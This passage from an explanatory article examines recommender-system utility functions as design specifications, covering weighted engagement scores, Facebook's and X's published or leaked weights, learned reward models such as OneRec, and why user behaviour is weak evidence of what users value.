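# Utility functions as design specifications in recommender systems, and where they part from users' interests

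## The utility function as the specification of a recommender

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a person from a set too large for anyone to look through. The items may be posts in a social feed, videos, songs, news stories or products in a shop. A search engine also orders items, but it starts from a query the person types. A recommender usually has no query, so its designers need another basis for ranking items. They use a mathematical function, which researchers call the utility function, to give each item a score for each person. Much of the argument about feeds and streaming services is about what that function rewards and how well this matches what is good for the people who use the service.

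*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that many commercial recommenders share. A moderation step removes items that break the platform's rules. When someone opens the app, a fast, fairly crude program narrows the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model then scores each candidate, mostly by predicting what the person would do with it (click, share, keep watching), and the highest-scoring items go into the feed. Often a final step compares the chosen items with one another to avoid showing the person many posts on the same subject. Most of the personalisation happens in the ranking step, which uses the utility function.

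The formal definition of the problem goes back to the mid-1990s. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin, in *Recommendation Technologies*, a survey of the field's first decade, set it out like this. Let C be the set of users and S the set of items. The utility function u assigns to every pair of user and item a value in a totally ordered set R, meaning that of any two different values one is always the higher:

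u : C × S → R

For each user c, the system then picks the item with the highest value:

s′(c) = arg max over s in S of u(c, s)

In early systems the value was a rating, but nobody rates everything. In an example from Adomavicius and Tuzhilin, Bob has rated three of four films but not *K-PAX*, which three other people rated 4, 2 and 3. The simplest way to predict his rating is to average theirs, which gives 3. A better way gives more weight to the people whose past ratings resemble his. Much research went into making such predictions accurate. In *Recommendations with a Purpose*, Jannach and Adomavicius reviewed 63 long papers from two years of the field's RecSys conference and found that about 85% measured accuracy at predicting ratings or ordering items.

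Accuracy concerns how well a system estimates u once someone has chosen it, but the definition doesn't specify which u to choose. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin write of maximising "the user's utility", and a few lines later say that utility can be an arbitrary function, "including a profit function". A shop that sets u to the margin on each sale satisfies the formula as well as a film club that sets u to enjoyment. It therefore helps to distinguish the utility function, which is whatever the system maximises, from the user's utility, which is the user's own welfare.

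### A specification without instructions

An ordinary software specification lists what the program must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks calls from call centres. The customers simply want the calls to stop. The specification turns this into requirements: the app must keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming number against it, and block the call only if the number is listed. The philosopher Raymond Turner says a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the app doesn't meet the requirements, the app is wrong and the programmers have to change it.

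The designers of a learned system don't write such a list. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes what an engineer does instead in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The engineer works out what behaviour is wanted, writes a function that such behaviour would maximise, trains the system on it, and checks the result. Usually the engineer has to repeat these steps several times, with an expensive training run each time. Many recommenders predict responses and combine the predictions, without this kind of trial and error, but there too people specify what counts as better and training produces the behaviour.

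Suppose a video service ranks by predicted watch time, and its feed fills up with low-quality cliffhangers because people sit through them. If the utility function is the specification, the system is working perfectly, and any fault lies in the function's failure to express what the designers wanted. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call what the designer intended the ideal specification and what the designer implemented the design specification, and they call a gap between the two misspecification. (The terms come from Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, whose essay opened a DeepMind safety blog that Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.) Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as only an observation about what its designer wants, made with particular situations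 in mind, and propose that the machine interpret it that way in new situations. Present-day rankers, as Stray and colleagues describe them, simply sort by the score.

A utility function can serve as a specification even though engineers revise it every few weeks. Programmers revise ordinary specifications too, which is why Turner grants that his definition is an idealisation. A stronger objection is that the function only partly determines the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues also count the training algorithm and the training environment as part of the specification. Still, the utility function is the part in which designers say what the system should achieve, so it is the right place to look for a mismatch with what they claim to want.

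### What a recommender is for

Philosophers of technology describe an artefact by its structure and by its function. A screwdriver's structure is a piece of metal with a handle, and its function is to drive screws. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, applies this distinction to machine learning. The structure consists of the training data, the learning procedure, and the resulting model. He divides function into the task, which is the output alone (such as filtering content), and the goal, which is the effect in the world to which the output contributes.

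de Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, draw a similar line between an artefact's direct aim and its ultimate aim. The direct aim of an MRI scanner is to produce images of a certain quality. The ultimate aim is to examine a patient's organs without cutting the patient open. They point out that the direct aim is often only an approximation of the ultimate one, "good enough" under the circumstances, and that how well it serves is a normative question. Their account deals with physical machines, though they believe it would adapt to software.

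A recommender's direct aim is to rank items by a score. Its ultimate aim lies outside the software, and the *stated function* is what the designers or owners say that aim is, for instance to show people things they will find worthwhile. It is called "stated" because a recommender can serve several ultimate aims at once, and owners need not mention all of them. Jannach and Adomavicius give the example of a film site whose recommender has the task of finding good items. The viewer's purpose may be an entertaining evening, and the company's may be more activity on the site. More watching suits the company but does not necessarily make the viewer more satisfied. The measure that engineers use to check the ranking may reflect neither purpose. Whichever purpose ought to count, a gap between the stated function and the utility function may mean that the designers made a mistake, or that the utility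 function accurately expresses something the owner wanted but did not say.

### From stated function to effect

Four things stand in a row here:

stated function → utility function → trained model → effect on the user

Something can go wrong at each arrow.

To turn the stated function into a utility function, designers have to replace what they care about with something they can compute. Stray and colleagues imagine a news service that wants its readers to understand and tolerate political views other than their own. The team decides to pursue this by recommending more diverse articles. That assumes that readers now see too little diversity and that more of it would make them more tolerant, and the evidence is mixed on both points. Next, the team writes a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles contains constructive contributions from several perspectives. It trains a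 model to predict their answers and uses the predictions in the ranking. The system is then maximising a predicted answer to a question about a property that may or may not produce tolerance. Each substitution is reasonable, and a company that wanted to achieve this goal would have trouble avoiding it. Stray and colleagues remark that most metrics are proxies in this sense, standing in for something that designers cannot measure directly.

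Training is another source of error. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that current algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best behaviour, so an engineer may write the right function and still get the wrong system. In recommenders, the more common problem is bad prediction. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, most of which already asked users about individual items and trained models to predict the answers. At one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with users' actual answers, though better was possible in some cases. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation, so a ranker using that model would be maximising a poor estimate of users' answers, even if "would this person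 say it was worth their time?" were exactly the right thing to maximise. Kenton and colleagues also describe the possibility that a trained model ends up optimising for something that agrees with the intended objective only under the conditions of training.

The last link is from the model to the person. A ranking affects people over months through what they go on to watch, read and do, in a product that also has notifications, comments and friends. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's subjective well-being improved when they deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks. But deactivating an account removes the friends and comments along with the ranking. Most studies in this area, according to Stray and colleagues, were not designed to separate these influences. So a designer can know what a utility function rewards, and that the model follows it well, and still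 know little about how it affects people's lives.

The step from stated function to utility function matters most for users' interests, because later steps cannot correct a mistake made there. More data and better training bring the model closer to the utility function, whether or not that function serves users' interests.

### Three readings of the user's interests

A company that promises its users something worthwhile must still specify what it means by worthwhile. Kenton and colleagues repeat the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI system might be aligned to, three of which apply to a single user: the preferences a person's choices reveal, the preferences the person would have if well informed, and the person's interest or well-being. For a recommender, these are what people choose in the moment, what they endorse when they think about it, and what actually benefits them.

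Suppose a nurse gets home at eleven, opens a streaming app and puts on the third episode of a crime series. If asked about it on Sunday, she would say she wishes she spent her evenings on the documentaries she keeps saving for later. Sleep would do her the most good that night, since her shift starts at six. A recommender that follows her choices offers episode four, while one that follows her considered judgement offers a documentary. One that tries to follow her benefit cannot recommend going to bed unless someone has added that option to S, because maximizing over S always selects an item in S.

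Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe clashes like the one between the crime series and the documentaries in terms of meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. Ashton and Franklin think that recommenders need information about meta-preferences because recommendations can change people's tastes, and one can't tell from a record of what caused the change whether the person welcomes it.

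Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from what people do. Stafford writes in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* that the music he says he likes is rather different from the music he plays. He says economists give more weight to revealed preferences, since people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger. Recommenders collect both kinds of evidence under other names. Schnabel et al. (2020) distinguish implicit feedback, which a system records passively as people click, hover and scroll, from explicit feedback such as ratings, which takes people some effort to give.

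Revealed preference roughly corresponds to momentary choice, and stated preference to considered judgement, but a thumbs-up at midnight is a stated preference that may not be considered. Neither kind of evidence shows directly what benefits a person. Behaviour is an imperfect guide even to what people want, for reasons that Stray and colleagues say include cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI about an article by Stray and two co-authors, says outright that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them.

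The three readings would differ much less on the view that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls preferentist, which holds that human behaviour is roughly the maximising of preferences that one could write down as a utility function. If so, a system that learned to predict choices would be learning what people want. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) find much the same idea in the usual account of recommenders, on which they estimate users' preferences and so recommend good items. They point out that this account is also a moral justification, because it measures how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied. They reject it, and they state in their subtitle that recommenders "lack a coherent normative foundation". The nurse's case shows at least part of the difficulty, since anyone who says that the app is good for her because it satisfies her preferences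 has to say which ones.

### Four things a platform can maximise

A company has several objectives at once, so "the function" can refer to more than one thing. People who say that a platform maximises engagement (the clicks, likes, shares and viewing time that items receive) may mean any of these objectives. Cunningham and colleagues divide them into four levels.

| Level | What people use it for | Typical measures |
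|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see content that breaks the rules |
| Holdback objective | Team goals over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout group that does not get the new features | Change in daily users, items seen, quality |
| Launch objective | Deciding whether to release a feature, after an experiment of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, items seen, quality |
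| Value function | Ordering items for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

Only the value function meets the formal definition of a utility function, a score for each pair of user and item. The other three govern the people who write the value function. They are also loosely part of the specification, since a term that fails its launch test never reaches users. Stray and colleagues add that teams often set guardrails, which are numerical limits on how much a later change may lower a measure the company has decided to protect.

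The levels can favour opposite decisions. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. The most important changes removed the penalties for clickbait and for pages built to carry adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take both cases partly from books about the companies, so few details are available. But if the figures are right, a team deciding on a two-week test of activity would have dropped Facebook's quality terms and rejected YouTube's change, while a team with the same idea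 of the platform's purpose but a longer comparison would have done the opposite.

A platform's value function may therefore maximise engagement even though the company does not. Its managers watch revenue and the number of people who come back, and they would like a value function that brings people back in the long run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the core of the ranking score is typically a weighted sum of predicted actions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments, and there is no agreed way to find the weights that maximise long-term retention, meaning whether and how often users choose to return. Experiments would have to be so large and so long that a company can try only a few combinations, and unobserved differences between users distort estimates from past data. The weights in use are therefore partly a guess at what would serve the company's own goals.

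## How predicted actions are weighted into a ranking score

Engineers start from a log when they build the weighted sum at the core of a ranking score. Each time the service shows someone a post, it records the person, the post, and what the person did next, such as liking it, replying, reporting it, or scrolling past. Each showing becomes a row of training data with a column for every kind of action. A column holds 1 if the person took that action and 0 if they didn't.

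The engineers then train a model to predict those columns for posts the person hasn't seen. For each action, the model outputs a probability p. Training adds a penalty of −log p when the person acted and −log(1 − p) when they didn't. The average penalty is smallest when the probabilities match what people do, so that about 5% of the posts with a predicted reply probability of 5% get a reply. The match matters because the next step multiplies each probability by a weight. If the model predicted twice the true probability for every reply, the feed would be the same as if someone had doubled the weight on replies.

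That next step multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. For a user c, an item s and a weight w for each action a:

score(c, s) = Σ over a of w(a) × P(a | c, s)

Suppose the company gets w(a) points whenever a user takes action a. The score is then the number of points it can expect from showing item s to user c, and the items with the highest scores come first. Actions the company wants to avoid, such as reports, get negative weights.

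This invented example has two posts and three actions. A like has a weight of 1 and a report has a weight of −50. The last two columns give each post's score when a reply has a weight of 10 and when it has a weight of 1.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.34 | −0.11 |

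With the higher reply weight, post B's score is 0.04 from likes plus 0.50 from replies minus 0.20 for reports, which puts it well above post A. With the lower weight, its score falls below zero and post A ranks first. The order switches when the reply weight passes 5.25. The predictions are the same in both cases, and a better model wouldn't settle which post should rank first, because the disagreement is about how much a reply is worth.

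Only the ratios between the weights affect the order, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. If a reply has a weight of 10 and a like has a weight of 1, the designers are treating one percentage point of reply probability as worth ten percentage points of like probability. The ranker can't run without such a rate, though few people would have a firm opinion about what it should be.

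The README file of X's ranking code lists filters that run before scoring and remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts with words the user has muted (X, 2026). Other filters run after sorting and remove deleted posts, spam and gore. Enough predicted likes can make up for the negative weight on a predicted report, but they can't bring back a post that a filter has removed.

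### Choosing the weights

One way to set the weights is to learn them from data, which requires a record of the outcome the company wants. Clicks and plays are easy to record because each one follows from a particular item. Retention is much harder to link to particular items. If a person sees hundreds of posts on Wednesday and comes back on Thursday, the log doesn't show which of them, if any, brought her back.

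Another way is to run experiments, and some rough arithmetic shows why a company can try only a few combinations of weights like this. Suppose half of a service's users return on any given day, and the company wants to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point. By the standard rule of thumb (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.25 / 0.001² = 4,000,000 people.

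Ten weights with two possible settings each make 1,024 combinations, and testing them all would take about four billion people. Statisticians can use fewer by varying all ten weights at once and estimating each one's effect separately. This works well only if the effect of one weight doesn't depend much on the others, and in a ranking it often does. In the invented example, post B loses its lead when the reply weight falls to 5.25, but if reports had no weight, it would keep its lead until the reply weight fell to 1.5.

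Checking past data for whether people whose feeds led to many replies came back more often is easier than running an experiment, but it would make replies look more valuable than they are. Those people probably did come back more often, but sociable people reply more and come back more whatever the ranking does. Even a clean experiment has to last long enough, as Facebook's test of removing quality terms showed.

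Engineers adjust the weights by hand, run a short test and adjust them again. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicts several kinds of engagement and satisfaction and combines the predictions with manually tuned weights. Twitter's weights changed so often that the company stored them outside its code, according to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed the code for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

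### From star ratings to watch time

Recommenders did not start out with dozens of predicted actions. In 2006 Netflix, which then sent out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its members' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The contest measured accuracy by root-mean-square error. For each rating one takes the difference between the prediction r̂ and the actual rating r, squares it, averages the squares and takes the root:

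RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (r − r̂)² )

A team won the Netflix Prize in 2009, but Netflix never used the full winning system. Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 Stars* that the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort. Netflix's business had also changed by then. People ordering DVDs chose films for a later evening, while people streaming wanted something to watch immediately, and Netflix could see whether they finished it. RMSE also counts a rating error equally whether the film is at the top of the list or one nobody would choose.

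Their article already illustrated ranking with a simple weighted sum of two terms, a film's popularity and its predicted rating. They suggested learning the weights from past data.

One advantage of star ratings over most later signals is that the viewer is at least trying to express an opinion. However, most people don't rate most things, while everybody clicks. YouTube first used clicks to decide what to recommend, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there. But people click on a title and thumbnail before they have seen the video, so ranking by clicks rewards whoever makes the most tempting titles and thumbnails.

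In 2012 YouTube switched from views to watch time, reasoning that people who got what they wanted would keep watching. Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change, a fairly clear example of a company accepting a drop in an old measure because it no longer trusted that measure.

Watch time is harder to predict than a click because it is a number rather than a yes or no, and it is zero for nearly every video the service shows, since people ignore most of what they see. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) kept logistic regression, the ordinary method for predicting clicks, but changed how much each training example counted. A video that the person saw but didn't click counted once, and a video they clicked counted T times, where T was the time they spent watching it.

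To see why this works, take N showings of similar videos to similar people, k of which led to a click. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which are the clicked examples divided by the unclicked ones, k / (N − k). With the new weighting, each click counts as its watch time, so the odds become

odds = Σ T / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns the numerator into E[T], the average watch time per showing with the ignored showings counted as zero. The denominator becomes 1 − P, where P is the share of showings that led to a click:

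odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P)

Since P is small, this is close to E[T]. The model outputs the logarithm of the odds, so to rank videos, the system takes the exponential of that output and uses the result as the expected watch time.

In a hypothetical example, two videos are each shown 1,000 times. An honest documentary gets 20 clicks, and each viewer stays for 300 seconds. A video with a misleading thumbnail gets 50 clicks, and each viewer leaves after 60 seconds. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first. Ranking by weighted odds puts the documentary first, because its odds are 6,000 / 980, or about 6.1, while the other video's are 3,000 / 950, or about 3.2. These odds are within a few percent of the true averages, which are 6 and 3 seconds per showing.

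Watch time is biased toward long videos, which can collect more of it than short ones regardless of what the viewer thinks of them. It also can't distinguish an absorbed viewer from one who has fallen asleep. By 2019, YouTube's ranker was predicting likes and dismissals as well as clicks and watch time. Other platforms have added predicted answers to survey questions. Each change of target fixed a clear flaw in the previous one, but when designers use several targets, they also have to decide how much weight to give each.

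### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the weights in its ranking score to suit a new, publicly announced goal. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that product teams would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that connecting with people one cares about can be good for well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He also warned that people would spend less time on Facebook. Of the three readings of users' interests, he was promising actual benefit, and he was willing to give up some momentary choice to get it.

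A ranker can't detect whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook assigned points to different types of interaction. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report the scale in their *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, based on internal documents they obtained. A like was worth one point; an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five; and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text was worth thirty. Facebook then applied multipliers according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

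Weighting comments above likes was a reasonable first guess. Writing a comment takes more effort than clicking "like", and a long exchange with a friend is closer to what Zuckerberg described than scrolling through videos. But a furious argument under a news story also consists of significant comments. Zuckerberg's announcement had included whether interactions were good for people, but the points measured only how much people wrote to each other.

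Publishers and politicians noticed within months. Jonah Peretti, who ran the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook executive that divisive material was doing unusually well and that his staff felt pressure to make more of it. Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed the rise to the new ranking. Data scientists at the company wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. These are internal memos and the impressions of interested parties, so they don't measure how much of the anger the weights caused. Still, some of the people complaining were benefiting from the change and had little reason to invent the problem.

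Facebook's staff proposed removing the part of the score that rewarded a post for the reshares and comments it was likely to gather after the viewer passed it on. Removing it reduced the spread of false content in tests, and Facebook did so for posts on health and civic matters. When the staff suggested going further, Zuckerberg did not want the change if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, according to a 2020 memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. He must have meant the metric of that name, so the company was now protecting the proxy from a change meant to serve its original purpose. In 2021 Facebook announced that it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

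*Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the same collection of leaked documents to trace how Facebook weighted the angry-face emoji. From 2017, every emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like. In 2018, Facebook cut the angry face to four times a like. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. In 2020, the company cut all the reactions to one and a half times a like, and in September of that year it cut the angry face to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

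The 2018 change may have done what Facebook wanted rather than been a mistake. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's staff had worried during 2017 because people were commenting and posting less. A score that rewards comments and reshares is an obvious remedy. Zuckerberg may well have believed what he wrote about well-being in January 2018, since the aims of increasing activity and improving well-being overlap considerably. However, an angry comment counts towards activity without improving well-being.

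### The formula that Twitter and X published

Outsiders know Facebook's point values from a leak. Twitter published its weights, along with much of its ranking code, on 31 March 2023. Narayanan calls this the first time a major social media platform had disclosed its engagement formula. He found that the formula had a standard design, which multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results.

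PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces Twitter's list of weights as it stood in April 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Opening a post's conversation and staying for at least two minutes had a weight of 10, while watching half of a video had a weight of only 0.005. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply counts as much as 27 reposts, not 13.5. The two figures may come from different versions of the file, since Narayanan notes that Twitter had already updated it once. CSMaP also quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who said on the day of the release that replies were the most important signal and that this was very similar to Facebook's meaningful social interactions.

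Twitter later became X, and in January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the new ranking code and to update it every four weeks. The first release came on 20 January. PPC Land (2026) describes a model derived from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, which predicts 15 kinds of action from a user's history of engagement:

- *In favour of a post:* like, reply, repost, quote, click, click on the author's profile, view a video, expand a photo, share, dwell (stay on the post), follow the author.
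- *Against a post:* "not interested", block the author, mute the author, report.

X lists the same 15 actions in the README of its May release, but people who read the code counted more. Codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* finds 18 probabilities and one other metric in the scoring program, and the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale counts 22 weighted actions in the May version. Part of the difference is probably that the README groups actions that the program treats separately, such as different ways of sharing a post. Everyone who lists the negative terms names the same four.

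Neither release included the weights. PPC Land notes that a reader of the January code couldn't tell whether a like counted for 0.1, 1 or 10. *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, by the developer Björn Roberg, describes an attempt to build the May version. The program refers to FAVORITE_WEIGHT, REPORT_WEIGHT and more than sixty other named values, but the file that should contain them was missing. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that a Cornell computer scientist called the published code "redacted". X stated in the README that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", but that claim covers only the inputs the model uses to predict what people will do. People were still setting the weights by hand, and these determine how much each prediction counts toward the ranking score.

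X released the values on 13 August 2026. Kumari confirms in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the release included them, and Antipov (2026) gives them in detail in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). A dash in the table means that the 2023 list had no separate weight for the action.

| Predicted action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
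|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Send in a direct message | – | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Within a day or so of the August release, people were claiming that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note to the code to correct them. The report weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received. According to Antipov, X also explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a typical like probability is p, the like term is 0.5p and the report term is less than 0.234p, so on average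 reports affect the score less than half as much as likes do. Reports matter much more for the occasional post that does provoke them. A post with a 1 in 500 chance of being reported loses 0.468 points, nearly as much as the 0.5 points it would gain from a like that was certain.

So a weight reflects both how much the company cares about an action and how rare the action is. The unofficial analysis in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* draws the same conclusion from the comments in the code. Readers therefore can't infer X's priorities directly from the table, or from the fortyfold gap in Antipov's title, since people copy links much less often than they like posts. Comparing the two columns is risky for the same reason. The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, but this doesn't establish that X chose to reward argument less, because the prediction model changed in between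 and people's habits may have too. Without the typical probabilities, one can't work out how far the influence of replies fell.

X now counts whether people pause on a post while scrolling, a difference from 2023 that doesn't depend on such details. Narayanan found no sign that Twitter did this in 2023, and he was pleased, because people can't help staring at trashy content that they would never choose to share. JOPR finds a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds of looking add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

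After the sum, X adjusts the scores further. By JOPR's account a post with a negative total gets a tiny positive score, which keeps it in the running but behind every post with a better total. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, which fits the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of the author's posts already ranked higher. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A post from a small account may get a lift to around the fifteenth place, and a last step spreads similar posts apart. The multiplier for repeated authors and the spreading step both depend on what else is in the feed, so the finished ranking no longer fits the textbook definition, in which every pair of user and item has a score of its own.

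X had a problem with replies similar to Facebook's with comments. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to a study that found X's feed amplified posts at odds with users' values. He wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of the same, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. X's remedy was to give more weight to replies that were likely to go to a friend. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by mutual follows, which makes the weight 20, or four times the usual one. Bier also claimed a large drop in ragebait, but Engadget's writer saw no sign of it in their own feed. The weight on replies to strangers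 is unchanged, so a stranger's infuriating post ranks lower only when friends' posts overtake it.

*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's later and unconfirmed analysis of X's releases, traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 later in the autumn, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. X says predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post with such a label, but Mick couldn't confirm that the final switch was on. If it is, X has gone beyond adjusting the weight on replies and begun to distinguish between kinds of reply, which the original weighted sum couldn't do.

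### When a network learns the weights

Some newer recommenders have no list of weights. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, replaced much of its pipeline with OneRec, which Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *OneRec Technical Report*. OneRec generates its recommendations directly by producing short codes that stand for videos, much as a language model generates words. Most rankers instead score candidates that another program has picked out.

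The model's training has two main stages. In the first, it learns to imitate past data by predicting which videos people went on to watch. The second is reinforcement learning. The model produces a batch of possible recommendations for a given user, and a second network, the reward model, scores each one. Training then makes recommendations with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

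Zhou and colleagues call this number the P-Score, and it takes the place of the weighted sum. Separate branches of the reward model learn to predict separate actions, such as a like or a long view. A final layer combines what the branches have learned with information about the user and the video to produce the score. The engineers train both the branches and the final layer on recorded actions, so nobody sets by hand how many likes a comment is worth. That trade-off can differ between users, and it is represented only implicitly in the network's parameters.

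Such a system still has a specification. People decide which actions count as successes in the training data and how the final layer learns from them. They also add other rewards. One of OneRec's penalizes output that doesn't correspond to a real video, and another lets the company steer against particular kinds of content. Together with the trained reward model, these choices replace the list of weights, but they are harder to inspect and correct. When Facebook's staff stopped trusting the angry reaction, they could set its weight to zero. An engineer who thought OneRec's P-Score overrated some action would have to change the training data or method, retrain the reward model, retrain the recommender against it, and check whether the change had worked.

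A learned reward can be wrong about some videos, and reinforcement learning tends to find the videos whose rewards are too high. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the second version of the system, which relies more on what real users do, partly for this reason. A video counts as a success if the person watched it for longer than they had watched most videos of similar length, and as a failure if they said they disliked it. Comparing videos of similar length removes the advantage that plain watch time gave to long ones. But this scoring rule was written by people, and it still mostly rewards viewing.

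Kuaishou also had to decide whether the new system was better than the old one. Zhou and colleagues report that in tests on the company's two main apps, time spent in the app, a familiar launch objective, rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. The reward model can learn how to weigh a like against a long view, but people at Kuaishou chose to count the extra time as an improvement.

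## Why what users do is weak evidence of what they value

Companies set targets like Kuaishou's, more time in the app, on the reasoning that people who use a service for longer must be getting more out of it. In a September blog post for video creators, YouTube (2012) gave this reason for its switch to watch time. More watching, it wrote, "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The company also expected more revenue for its partners, and it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including what the person watched next.

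Watch time is a sensible first guess at what users value. People have other things to do, so if they stay, they presumably prefer staying. But the guess assumes that people stop when they have had enough. Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside YouTube thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that the company was working on a measure of "quality watch time".

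*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) criticises developers for relying on behaviour alone. They prefer clicks to ratings, judge a new version by users' activity without asking users about it, and ignore what people say when it conflicts with what they do. One of the paper's examples comes from a 2014 conference talk by Neil Hunt. Netflix's main measure was whether people watched films, which couldn't distinguish between people who got value from the service and people who were addicted to it. People may also choose something only because the alternatives are worse.

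Ekstrand and Willemsen don't want to discard behavioural data. There is far more of it than of any other kind, and it predicts future behaviour very well. They quote Xavier Amatriain, co-author of the Netflix article on star ratings, as saying that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". But accurately predicting a click doesn't show that the click benefited the user. Their paper is an argument with examples, so it doesn't establish how far a behavioural target can depart from users' interests, or for which kinds of content.

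### A visitor with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a simplified user. They begin with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping, even while eating, that the host would move it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

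Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it, while *system 2* is reflective and looks ahead. The names come from psychology, but they borrow little more than the division itself. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so "utility" below means utility as system 2 judges it.

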